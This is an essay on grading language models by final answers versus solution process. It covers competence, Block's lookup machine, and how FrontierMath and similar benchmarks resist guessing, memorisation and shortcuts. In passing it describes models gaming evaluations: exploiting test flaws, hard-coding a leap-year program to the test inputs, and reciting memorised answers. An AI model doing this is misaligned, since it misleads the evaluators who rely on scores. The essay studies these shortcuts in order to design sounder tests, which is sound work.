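# Grading how a model reached a correct answer, and whether an unusual solution path is evidence of insight

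## What checking an answer shows and leaves out

Evaluators usually score a language model with an *outcome check*, which tests only its final answer, such as a number, a program or a finished proof. In *process grading*, a person or another program also judges the steps that led to the answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues observe in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) that scientific reasoning benchmarks still typically rely on outcome checks.

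A model can reach a correct answer by deriving it soundly, guessing, searching through candidates until one fits, remembering it from training data, exploiting a flaw in the test or having a new idea. Checking only the answer gives all of these the same mark. For some purposes that does no harm. But how the model reached the answer matters when people treat the score as evidence of a general ability (researchers call the score performance and the ability competence).

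### Outcome checks in mathematics, code and formal proof

The simplest outcome check compares an answer with a key. Every answer in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, is a whole number. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, could therefore grade it by exact string matching, in which a computer compares the characters of the model's final number with those in the key. Other answers need some tolerance. Ren and colleagues, whose problems include physics and chemistry, accept a number within 5% of the reference and any formula algebraically equal to it.

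For code, the answer key is a test suite, a set of inputs with the outputs that a correct program should return. Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The evaluator runs the model's program on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and passes the program if it returns no, yes, no, yes. Both a program that applies the calendar rule and one that only lists those four years with their answers would pass.

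A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check line by line, accepting a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, one of these languages. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". On November 21, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently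 written checkers accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026) logged in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the proof compile with zero errors and that an independent checker accepts the whole proof in under half an hour. These checks were largely mechanical, and nobody had to follow the argument to run them. The communities closed their statement by looking forward to work that will "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

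Lean code can compile and still prove something other than the paper's theorem, so the match between the two needs a separate check. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, sets out the tests that such code needs. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on a mathematics forum, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. In the code for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the main theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a substantial but lesser result.

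When the statement is right, checking the outcome takes little work, leaves little to argue about, and doesn't depend on a grader's taste. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library for themselves and got the same exported proof. In grade-school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues estimated that labelling a final answer takes one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with hundreds for a full worked solution.

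These qualities have also made outcome checks a training signal. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is training that rewards a model when an automatic check accepts its result. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. Earlier methods had drawn the reward from a second model that predicted human preferences, and RLVR put a verification function in its place. That removes the subjectivity of preference ratings and the cost of collecting them, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). In the form that *DéjàQ* (2026) gives, training adjusts the model $\pi_\theta$ to maximise the average value of

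$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where *x* is the problem and *y* the model's output. The reward *r* is 1 if the check accepts the output and 0 if it does not. The second term is a penalty, with weight β, for drifting too far from a reference version of the model. With an answer key as the check, *r* is 1 for a sound derivation of the right number and 1 for a lucky guess at it.

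### Two small examples

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 in both numbers gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. Cancelling removes a common factor, and 6 is not a factor of 16 or 64. The same method turns 13/34 into 1/4, although 13/34 is about 0.38.

A little algebra shows how lucky the first case was. If the numerator has digits *a* and *b* and the denominator has digits *b* and *c*, the fraction is (10*a* + *b*)/(10*b* + *c*), and striking out *b* leaves *a*/*c*. The two are equal exactly when *c*(9*a* + *b*) = 10*ab*. There are 720 ways to choose the three digits from 1 to 9, leaving out trivial cases such as 22/22, where all the digits are the same. Four of them satisfy the equation: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

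People can miss the error. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who once simplified 16/64 by cancelling the 6s in front of a class of engineering students. None of them remarked on it for more than a minute and a half.

The familiar way to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is to add them in order, which takes 99 additions. Another method pairs the numbers from opposite ends (1 + 100, 2 + 99, and so on to 50 + 51). Each of the 50 pairs adds up to 101, so the total is 50 × 101 = 5,050. The pairs must have equal sums because each step up from the low end matches an equal step down from the high end. The same is true of any evenly spaced list, though one with an odd number of terms leaves a middle term to add separately. In *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (American Scientist,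 2006), Brian Hayes describes other valid methods. One is to write the list twice, forwards and backwards, add the columns and halve the total. Another is to multiply the average of the numbers, 50½, by 100.

Both pupils match the answer key, so both get full marks. Comparing their work with the textbook's worked solution would not separate them either, because neither used the book's method and both would lose marks. The pupils differ in whether their methods are valid, and a grader can find that out only by reading each method and thinking it through.

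### Terms for what lies behind an answer

The *solution path* is the method by which a model got from problem to answer, whether or not anything records it. The *written derivation* is the argument the model presents as its solution. Many models also produce a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the text they generate before the final response. These three can differ. A pupil simplifying 16/64 might see that 64 is four times 16, know that the fraction is a quarter, and then write down the struck-out 6s because they look neat. Uesato and colleagues similarly warned that the steps a language model writes out do not necessarily represent its internal reasoning, most of which happens in the activations of the neural network.

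A *false positive* is a correct final answer reached by unsound reasoning, as with 16/64. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model they trained. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12, which is correct. They classed the derivation as incorrect, but a lenient grader might have called the error a slip of wording, since the model did the right multiplications. Grading even a derivation this simple takes judgment that checking the final answer does not.

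Skilled human readers are expensive, so evaluators often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's work. Ren and colleagues built a judge that receives the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, so that it assesses the method separately from the result. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) list several errors that earlier researchers had found in judge models, including verdicts that change with the wording of the instructions and higher marks for text in a style close to the judge's own.

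The word *insight* can refer to what a solver grasps or to what a reader learns from the solution, and the two are easily confused. From here on, *insight* means the solver's grasp of a structure that makes the problem solvable and carries over to related problems. *Explanatory value* means how much a solution helps its reader understand why the result holds.

The pairing method shows why insight and explanatory value need separate names. The method is usually presented with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy is supposed to have used it to finish a dull exercise almost at once. Hayes traced the story to a memorial volume of 1856, in which the boy hands in a slate with a single number on it. The volume mentions neither the series from 1 to 100 nor any method, and the earliest account of the pairs that Hayes found is in a biography of 1938. So the teacher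 could judge the boy only by his speed and an outcome check. A boy who had just discovered the pairs would have handed in the same slate as one who had learned the formula at home. The slate also had no explanatory value, however much insight lay behind it. Conversely, a pupil could copy the pairing argument out of a book, and a reader could learn a good deal from the page without being able to tell whether the pupil understood it.

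A related problem can help to tell such pupils apart. In one of the versions Hayes collected, Gauss adds 81,297 + 81,495 + 81,693 and so on up to 100,899, a hundred numbers spaced 198 apart. A pupil who only remembers the answer 5,050 cannot start on this sum, but one who understands the pairing can add the first and last numbers to get 182,196, then multiply by 50 to get 9,109,800.

### Where the contrast comes from

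In machine learning, the contrast between outcomes and process took its present form in 2022. *The spectrum*, an essay from the research organisation Ought, distinguished systems optimised for good results from systems built out of steps that people understand and can judge one by one. Later that year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested the difference on GSM8K. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and a model that imitated human worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. The gap was wider in the derivations, where annotators found a mistaken step in 19.8% of the first model's correct answers and 11.4% of the second's. These two figures are rough. The first would be 7.9% if both annotators had to see the mistake and 31.7% if only one did.

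In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this question with harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and about 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps. They trained one scoring model to predict whether a solution's final answer was right and another to predict whether each step was right, then had each choose the best of many candidate solutions. The step-trained model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems, clearly more than the other. The two models were trained on different data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment with identical data, where a large model supplied the labels instead of humans. Lightman and colleagues measured success by final answers, so their result shows that step labels help to find right answers, but not how many of the chosen solutions had sound reasoning. *Tandem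 Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that training on outcomes alone has since produced strong reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues gave the people who judged the steps the reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave theirs only the final answer, because seeing the reference solution might bias them towards one particular path. This difference matters mainly when a model reaches a correct answer by an unusual route instead of the textbook one. It is then unclear whether the grader should mark the answer down, ignore the route, or count the route as a sign of ability.

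## Deciding whether the process matters

Before grading, an evaluator has to decide what the score will be used to claim. Suppose a model is asked for the factors of 8,051 and answers 83 and 97. Its written argument is that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares *a*² − *b*² equals (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*), which here is 83 × 97. The evaluator would need different evidence to claim that the answer is right, that the argument can be relied on, or that the model will succeed on other problems of the kind.

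| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This answer is right | 8,051 equals 83 × 97 | A sound outcome check, here one multiplication |
| This argument can be relied on | Writing 8,051 as 90² − 7² proves that it equals 83 × 97 | Process grading, to confirm that every step follows |
| This model will succeed on other problems of the kind | The model can factor other four-digit numbers | Results on new numbers that represent the kind and, where those leave doubt, evidence about the method |

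### The case for grading only the answer

An outcome check is sound if it never accepts a wrong result. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 is a sound way to check that they are factors of 8,051. Testing a leap-year program on four years is unsound because a wrong program can pass. An answer that passes a sound check is right regardless of how the model found it, so someone who only needs the factors of 8,051 loses nothing if the model guessed them. The same is true of a school timetable without clashes or a delivery route under a certain length, which are hard to find but easy to check.

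Formal proofs are an unusual case because the result is itself an argument. When Lean accepts a proof, that one check shows both that the theorem holds and that the argument can be relied on, even if nobody understands it.

Grading the process also lets the grader's tastes affect the grade. A teacher who expects pupils to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on may distrust a solution that starts from 90². *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, points out that people judging a machine's intelligence may reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one. Block's example of a mindless machine that people accepted was a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father" and returning a stock question. Weizenbaum's own secretary asked to talk to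 it alone.

Readers can misjudge a written derivation, since fluent prose can hide a gap and odd notation can make a sound step look wrong. Even on grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about whether a derivation contained a mistake. If people will use only the answer, and there is a reliable way to check it, grading the process adds expense and makes the score less reliable.

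### What a right answer leaves open

A bad argument can produce a right answer, as when someone cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Anyone who reuses such a method will eventually get something wrong, so a person who plans to build on a derivation needs its steps checked as well as its answer.

Test scores can predict a model's success on other problems without any knowledge of its method, provided the test problems are a random sample of the problems the claim is about. One right answer is weak evidence. Twenty out of twenty is much stronger, because a model that solves 80% of such problems would get that score only about 1% of the time. But test problems often aren't a random sample. Some may have been in the training data, and people will use the model on problems unlike any in the test. The prediction then depends on how the model reaches its answers. A model that memorised the factors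 of every number in a published test could get full marks and fail on the next number, while one that can find a difference of squares has a way to start on a new number.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's performance, which is how well it does on a task, from its competence, which is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) identifies two biases that lead evaluators to underrate language models: overlooking outside factors that stop a competent model from performing well, and dismissing methods that differ from human ones.

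Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student might pass an exam by cheating, or know the material and fail from nerves. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the rule that passing a single test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not prove that it is absent. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers consider both kinds of error when they test people, but almost only the first when they test language models. In their view, these researchers ask whether a model cheated when it succeeds, but tend to conclude that it lacks the ability when it fails.

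One reason a competent model may fail is that the task demands something besides the ability being tested. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better.

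A model may also have too little computation for the problem. The same model can fail a problem when limited to a short reasoning trace and solve it when allowed a longer one.

Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues studied networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. A network could already contain a general method for these sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised interfered with the method. Further training removed the memorised answers.

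The danger here is that a model's defenders can blame any failure on some outside factor. A dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard such cases are to settle. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person at completing analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet, saw the scores drop, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did poorly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

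For such cases, Millière and Rathkopf propose treating a demand as separate from the ability if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when it succeeds. This criterion is reasonable but hard to apply from outside the model, and they acknowledge that looking inside is the most direct way to find out. An evaluator who sees only answers can at least give the model more tokens, clearer instructions or a calculator and see whether the failures go away.

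### Block's lookup machine

Block imagined a machine that, unlike the cheating student, could answer any new question without being exposed. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

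Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time. A very large team of programmers lists all of those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. The machine then needs only a simple search:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
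3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. They continue in this way until the hour is up.

The machine would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. The man's play is brilliant, but it is not evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that even a perfect capacity to give sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on the sort of processing that produces them.

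On Block's view, some kinds of processing rule out intelligence but many others do not, so intelligent beings need not think as people do. Suppose we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and psychologists then found that their minds worked by mechanisms quite different from ours. Block says that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism".

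### Replies to Block

Block used the machine to attack a definition of intelligence, and he argued that a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. That was his answer to the common objection that the machine could never exist. He himself estimated that it would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants this and argues that it leaves the test nearly as useful as before. Passing cannot prove with logical certainty that a machine has more than a table inside. But it can provide statistical proof, given very weak assumptions about what is physically possible. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out the limits. He took speech to carry about 16.7 bits of information per second (200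 words a minute at 5 bits a word). Each extra second of conversation therefore multiplies the number of conversations to store by 2^16.7, or roughly 100,000. A memory of *N* bits can cover a conversation of about

$$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{16.7} \text{ seconds.}$$

For a memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, *t* is about 37 seconds. But signals would take billions of years to cross it, and a machine small enough to fetch its replies in time could keep going for only about 27 seconds. At a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile would last less than six seconds.

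Shieber's argument is the more useful one for evaluators, because they work with real machines. A model that answers well throughout a long conversation in which the judge may ask anything is not relying on a complete table. The argument does not cover an ordinary benchmark, because a published list of a thousand questions and answers fits easily on a phone, and a model that had stored the list would need no other ability to pass.

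Another objection is that people could in principle converse for ever, whereas the machine must eventually run out of stored replies. Block accepted that people probably do have this unlimited capacity, if one ignores boredom, death and the limits of memory. But ignoring these limits means separating the mechanisms for language from those for memory and motivation, which already involves a theory of internal processes. An evaluator who defines competence as a capacity under ideal conditions is therefore relying on more than observed behaviour. Block gave a similar answer to the proposal that an intelligent system must also avoid an exponential explosion of search. He had argued that intelligence depends on the process, and this proposal adds a condition on the process.

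McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that the table might be intelligent after all. If an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind is possible, it can pass through only a finite number of states in one hour. An automatic procedure could therefore work out all its replies in advance and store them, much as a programmer speeds up a program by saving a result instead of recalculating it. If the original model was intelligent, McDermott argues, we have no good reason to deny that the table is too.

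Block would probably not have accepted this. He held that the machine's processing is so elementary that it would be unintelligent even if it had come into being by cosmic accident, and a table derived from a good program is processed just as simply. McDermott describes the table as having the same intelligence with a shorter lifespan, so both agree that it has no answers after the first hour. An evaluator who wants to predict success on problems outside the table therefore doesn't need to settle the dispute.

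### When the method is not a human one

Millière and Rathkopf judge a model's strategy by whether it is robust and works across the range of problems, regardless of whether it resembles what people do. Many people feel instead that a model hasn't really solved a problem unless it solves it as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf call one form of this view "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that any substantial difference from human strategy shows that a model's solution lacks generality, even when the model matches or exceeds average human performance.

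A draft of the article gives the example of a model that does addition using a giant lookup table of memorised sums. The model would not be competent at addition, because it could not apply what it had stored to new cases. A table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries but does not include 1,000 + 1. A model that has learned a general algorithm can count as competent, even if the algorithm looks strange to us.

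One unfamiliar way to add 478 and 356 is to add each column without carrying, which gives 724, write the carries as a separate number, 110, and then add those two numbers in the same way, repeating until nothing is left to carry. Here one repetition gives the answer, 834. Few people add like this, and a grader who compared it with the school method would find the intermediate number 724 baffling. Yet it works for whole numbers of any length. Both methods rely on the hundred sums of two single digits that children memorise, but they combine these facts according to a rule that covers every case.

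Millière and Rathkopf argue that research on language models has to start from human abilities, because we know of no others to look for. But they think researchers should use these abilities as a first guide to the search, not as conditions that every competent system must meet. This is their reply to the objection that human thought is the right standard because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and language models learn from text that humans wrote.

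They add that whether a model has an ability should be an empirical question. If the definition of an ability includes the physical machinery that produces it in people, no experiment could show that a silicon computer has it. So they would compare people and models by their algorithms and ignore the hardware. They may revise their list of abilities as researchers learn how models work, and end up with categories that fit machines better than people. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) also questions the assumption that evaluators should test models on benchmarks made for humans.

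This reply seems right, but it shows only that a method is not defective just because it differs from a human's. An evaluator still has to find out whether an unfamiliar method is general.

### Whether generality is enough

Generality is relative to a range of problems. The table of a million sums is completely general for numbers up to 999, and Block's machine is completely general for conversations of up to an hour. Such a table is enough if the evaluator's claim stays within its range, but the claim that the model can add covers an unlimited range, which no table can. Millière and Rathkopf's test therefore excludes a lookup table only once someone has specified which problems the claim covers. Block would say that the test measures the wrong thing even then, because his machine could cover the whole range and still have no intelligence. In practice the two positions rarely lead to different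 verdicts, because physical limits keep complete tables small.

A method can also be general in principle and still fail in practice. The difference-of-squares method can factor any odd composite number. The solver starts with the first whole number whose square is at least as large as the target, subtracts the target from that square and checks whether the remainder is itself a square (0 counts as one). If it isn't, the solver moves up by one and tries again. For 8,051, the first try, 90, succeeds. For 8,049, which is 3 × 2,683, the method takes 1,254 tries. A model with a limited number of tokens might factor 8,051 but run out of tokens on 8,049 using the same method, even though dividing by 3 would have factored 8,049 immediately.

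Evaluators also see only a finite number of answers, and more than one method could have produced them all. Later tests can rule out some methods by changing the problems, and researchers can sometimes look inside the network. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of evidence: that the behaviour survives changes to the task, that the network encodes the relevant information, and that it uses this information to produce its answers. Evidence of use is the strongest but also the scarcest, partly because collecting it requires access to the model's weights. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find what looks like a meaningful mechanism even when it contributes little to what the network does.

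Whether generality is enough depends on the claim. A reader can rely on a particular argument without it, since the derivation from 90² − 7² is sound even if the model could never factor another number. Predicting success on other problems requires a method that works over the right range of problems within the model's computing limits. Generality is not enough to credit a model with insight. A program that divides 8,051 by each prime in turn reaches 83 on its twenty-third attempt, and the same procedure works for every whole number, but it does not use the fact that 8,051 is 49 less than a perfect square.

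## Choosing problems whose answers are hard to guess

An evaluator who checks only answers can still choose the questions, and this choice determines how much a correct answer proves. A model that guesses at random will be right half the time about whether 8,051 is prime, but it will almost never guess the factors 83 and 97.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. A model that guesses at random is right 0.1% of the time, but models rarely guess at random. If the model can tell that the answer must be a multiple of 50, only 20 candidates remain, and its chance rises to 5%. The evaluator can lower the chance by requiring correct answers to three variants of the problem. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all three right is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

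How much guessing distorts a score depends on how many problems the model can solve. The table is for a model that solves 10% of the problems and guesses the answers to the rest.

| How the model guesses | Chance of success per problem | Share of its right answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Blindly, among 1,000 numbers | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Among 20 candidates | 5% | 31% |
| Among 20 candidates, with three independent variants | 0.01% | 0.1% |

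Repeated attempts weaken the test, because a model with a 5% chance of being right on each attempt has a 34% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

The 0.01% figure holds only if the three guesses are independent, and they often aren't. A model may have found an unsound rule that happens to work for the whole family of variants. If it finds such a rule 5% of the time, it gets all three answers right 5% of the time, which is 400 times the calculated rate.

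The answer to one variant can also limit the possible answers to others. IMProofBench, which pairs proof questions with short-answer ones, gives an example in which the solver must say whether a statement holds for all finite groups, for all finite cyclic groups and for all finite abelian groups. (A group is a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition.) Three unrelated yes-or-no questions would have eight possible sets of answers, but every cyclic group is abelian, so only four sets are consistent here. A guesser who knows this has a one-in-four chance of getting all three right.

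### FrontierMath and its critics

The research group Epoch AI tried to make answers hard to guess in FrontierMath, its benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems. Each problem should be "guessproof", meaning that someone who has not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. The answer should therefore be a large number or a complicated mathematical object. Reviewers check each problem for this property, and a program checks the model's answer.

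The mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that guessing a number can be much easier than proving the guess correct. Kevin Buzzard relayed this point in van Doorn's *Proof or Bluff* (2025), a thread on a forum for Lean users. He compared Epoch AI's rule to asking mathematicians for an amazing compression algorithm, because a few digits have to represent a long and accurate piece of reasoning. He therefore thought that FrontierMath exaggerated language models' ability and that evaluators needed to check proofs, but he conceded that marking several models' proofs on 1,000 questions would be difficult and very expensive.

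Some evidence for this view came from OpenAI's model o3-mini, which OpenAI reported had solved 32% of FrontierMath when it could run Python code. David Matolcsi, a former olympiad medallist, tried the public version and reported in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025) that, as far as he knew, it could not solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write proofs. He had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers and had found it surprisingly hard to make creative ones in that format.

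The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI measured only 11% for the public model, and its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, replied to Matolcsi that nobody outside OpenAI could get the higher performance. But a FrontierMath contributor agreed that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are. This contributor had treated the 1% limit as a critical constraint, while Litt, who also wrote problems, had not fully taken it in. The limit is therefore better understood as a goal than as a measured property of every problem.

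### Making shortcuts fail

A large answer protects against blind guessing but not against a formula guessed from small cases. One of the samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* asks for the number of solutions of

$$x^3y + y^3z + z^3x = 0$$

in a finite number system with 5¹⁸ elements, leaving out the solution where all three are zero and counting multiples of a solution only once. A short program finds 6, 26 and 126 solutions in the systems with 5, 25 and 125 elements. This suggests 5ⁿ + 1 solutions for 5ⁿ elements. But a theorem about curves shows that the answer for *n* = 18 is 5¹⁸ + 6·5⁹ + 1. The guess is too low by 11,718,750, or about 0.0003%, so only an exact check would catch it.

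Even on this problem, a bad extrapolation can give the right answer. The theorem implies that the simple pattern holds up to *n* = 5 and first fails at *n* = 6, where the count is 5⁶ + 6·5³ + 1. A fast program could find that count by trying about 244 million pairs of values. A model might then guess that the extra term is 6·5^(n/2) whenever *n* is a multiple of 6. This guess is wrong at *n* = 12, where the term is subtracted, but it gives the right answer at *n* = 18. An author who knew of this mistake could have set the problem for *n* = 12 instead.

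Asking for more digits can make simulation impractical. Another sample problem concerns the remainders that powers of 2 and 3 leave on division by a prime. For the prime 7, the powers of 2 leave 2, 4, 1 and then repeat, while the powers of 3 leave 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. The solver must find, to seven decimal places, the proportion of primes for which the powers of 2 take longer to reach 1 than the powers of 3. Testing many primes soon gives the first few decimals. But if primes behave like random draws, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number tested, and seven decimals would take about 25 trillion primes. The obvious formula, which treats the conditions at different primes as independent, is almost right but goes wrong at 2 and 3.

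Problems should also be new, so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. Epoch AI keeps almost all of FrontierMath private, but OpenAI, which funded it, had the statements and solutions for 247 of the original 300 problems in the three lower tiers and 30 of the 50 in the hardest tier. Epoch AI reported in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* (October 2025) that it had seen no statistically significant difference between OpenAI models' results on the problems OpenAI had and on those it did not.

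An evaluator can change a well-known problem so that the usual trick fails. For example, the smallest value of *x* + 1/*x* for positive *x* is 2, because two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Replacing 1/*x* with 9/*x* changes the answer to 6, but the trick still works. Requiring *x* to be at least 2 in the original problem makes the trick fail, because the two terms can no longer be equal, and the answer becomes 2.5. A model that applies the trick without checking whether the terms can be equal will still answer 2.

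For their benchmark *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues changed 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset in two ways, only one of which let the original solution method still work. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower when the original method no longer worked. Part of the drop may come from the new problems being harder, but Huang and colleagues also found models applying a familiar method without checking that it still fitted.

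Finally, the evaluator should work through the likely mistakes and confirm that none of them gives the right answer. In one GSM8K problem, a company must deliver 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each in trucks that can carry 2,000 pounds. Each truck can hold only 26 whole stones, so three trucks take 78 and the company needs a fourth. A solver who just divides the total weight, 6,000 pounds, by 2,000 gets three trucks, which is wrong. If the order had been for 78 stones, the total would have been 5,850 pounds, and the same method, rounding up, would have given the correct answer of three. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* (2025), Grok 4 got the 80-stone problem right in all ten attempts through its API, Gemini 2.5 Pro in three and o4-mini-high in none.

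Whether these precautions work depends on the tools the model has. One problem from the 2025 AIME, an American school contest, is to find the number of ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. Solving it by hand takes some number theory and a lengthy case analysis. A Python script can count the triples directly, so Epoch AI advised readers to disregard xAI's scores for Grok 4 with Python on such contests.

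### What the solutions contained

Epoch AI also read the models' work. When it launched FrontierMath in 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reported that Glazer and colleagues still found a problem for which a few simple simulations were enough to guess the answer accurately. They argued from the low scores that guessing failed on the overwhelming majority of problems. That was a fair inference about those models, but a later model that is better at computation can also make better guesses.

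Glazer, who had the reasoning traces from o3-mini's high-scoring run, told Matolcsi that they were extremely long and that the model often caught its own errors and backtracked until it found a path it was confident in. That is more than a lucky guess, although the model could be confident in a path without having proved that it was correct.

In reviews that xAI and Google paid for but did not edit, Epoch AI found that Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think relied mostly on computation and background knowledge. One contest problem was to find the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The reference solution builds up from triangles to rectangles to the hexagon. Grok 4 set up coordinates and worked out a quadruple integral, which Epoch AI considered a perfectly good solution.

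Deep Think solved a variant of a public FrontierMath problem about a method of sorting lists. Sometimes it recalled the formula it needed from a 2020 paper, though it named the wrong source. Other times it tried to derive the formula, and succeeded only when it computed small cases and extrapolated. Deep Think also solved a problem in the hardest tier that no model had solved before, except in an earlier Gemini run that Epoch AI had overlooked. The problem's author, Jonathan Novak, said it belonged to a large class of problems that can be solved with essentially the same argument, and that the model's approach was identical to the one he had in mind.

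Epoch AI compared Deep Think's results with problem authors' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how much background knowledge, precise computation and creativity each problem required. Performance was lower on problems rated higher for background knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or precise computation (−0.24), but barely changed with creativity (−0.09, not statistically significant). Epoch AI took this as support for the view that better knowledge and more precise computation explained the model's progress. However, the correlations are weak, and the problem authors may have used the scale differently from one another. Epoch AI also pointed out that knowledge can replace creativity, since a solver who already knows a technique doesn't need to invent it.

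The clearest false positives came from an IMO problem about a snail crossing a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. The board contains hidden monsters, one in every row except the first and last and at most one in any column. Each time the snail meets a monster, it starts again from the top. The problem asks how many attempts the snail needs to guarantee a crossing. The answer is 3, which requires a clever strategy. Deep Think gave this answer in four of its ten solutions, but all four began by sending the snail down two neighbouring columns and left out the third attempt. Grok 4 gave the right number several times, with a plan to find the monsters in two neighbouring columns and then zigzag between them. The plan fails if those monsters are diagonally next to each other. An evaluator could catch this error by asking for the strategy as a program and running it on boards with monsters placed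 that way.

### The 2026 revision and current scores

By October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once, and Epoch AI judged that less than 70% were within their reach, according to its publications list, *AI in math*. The score had reached 94% by September 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd noted that October in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it".

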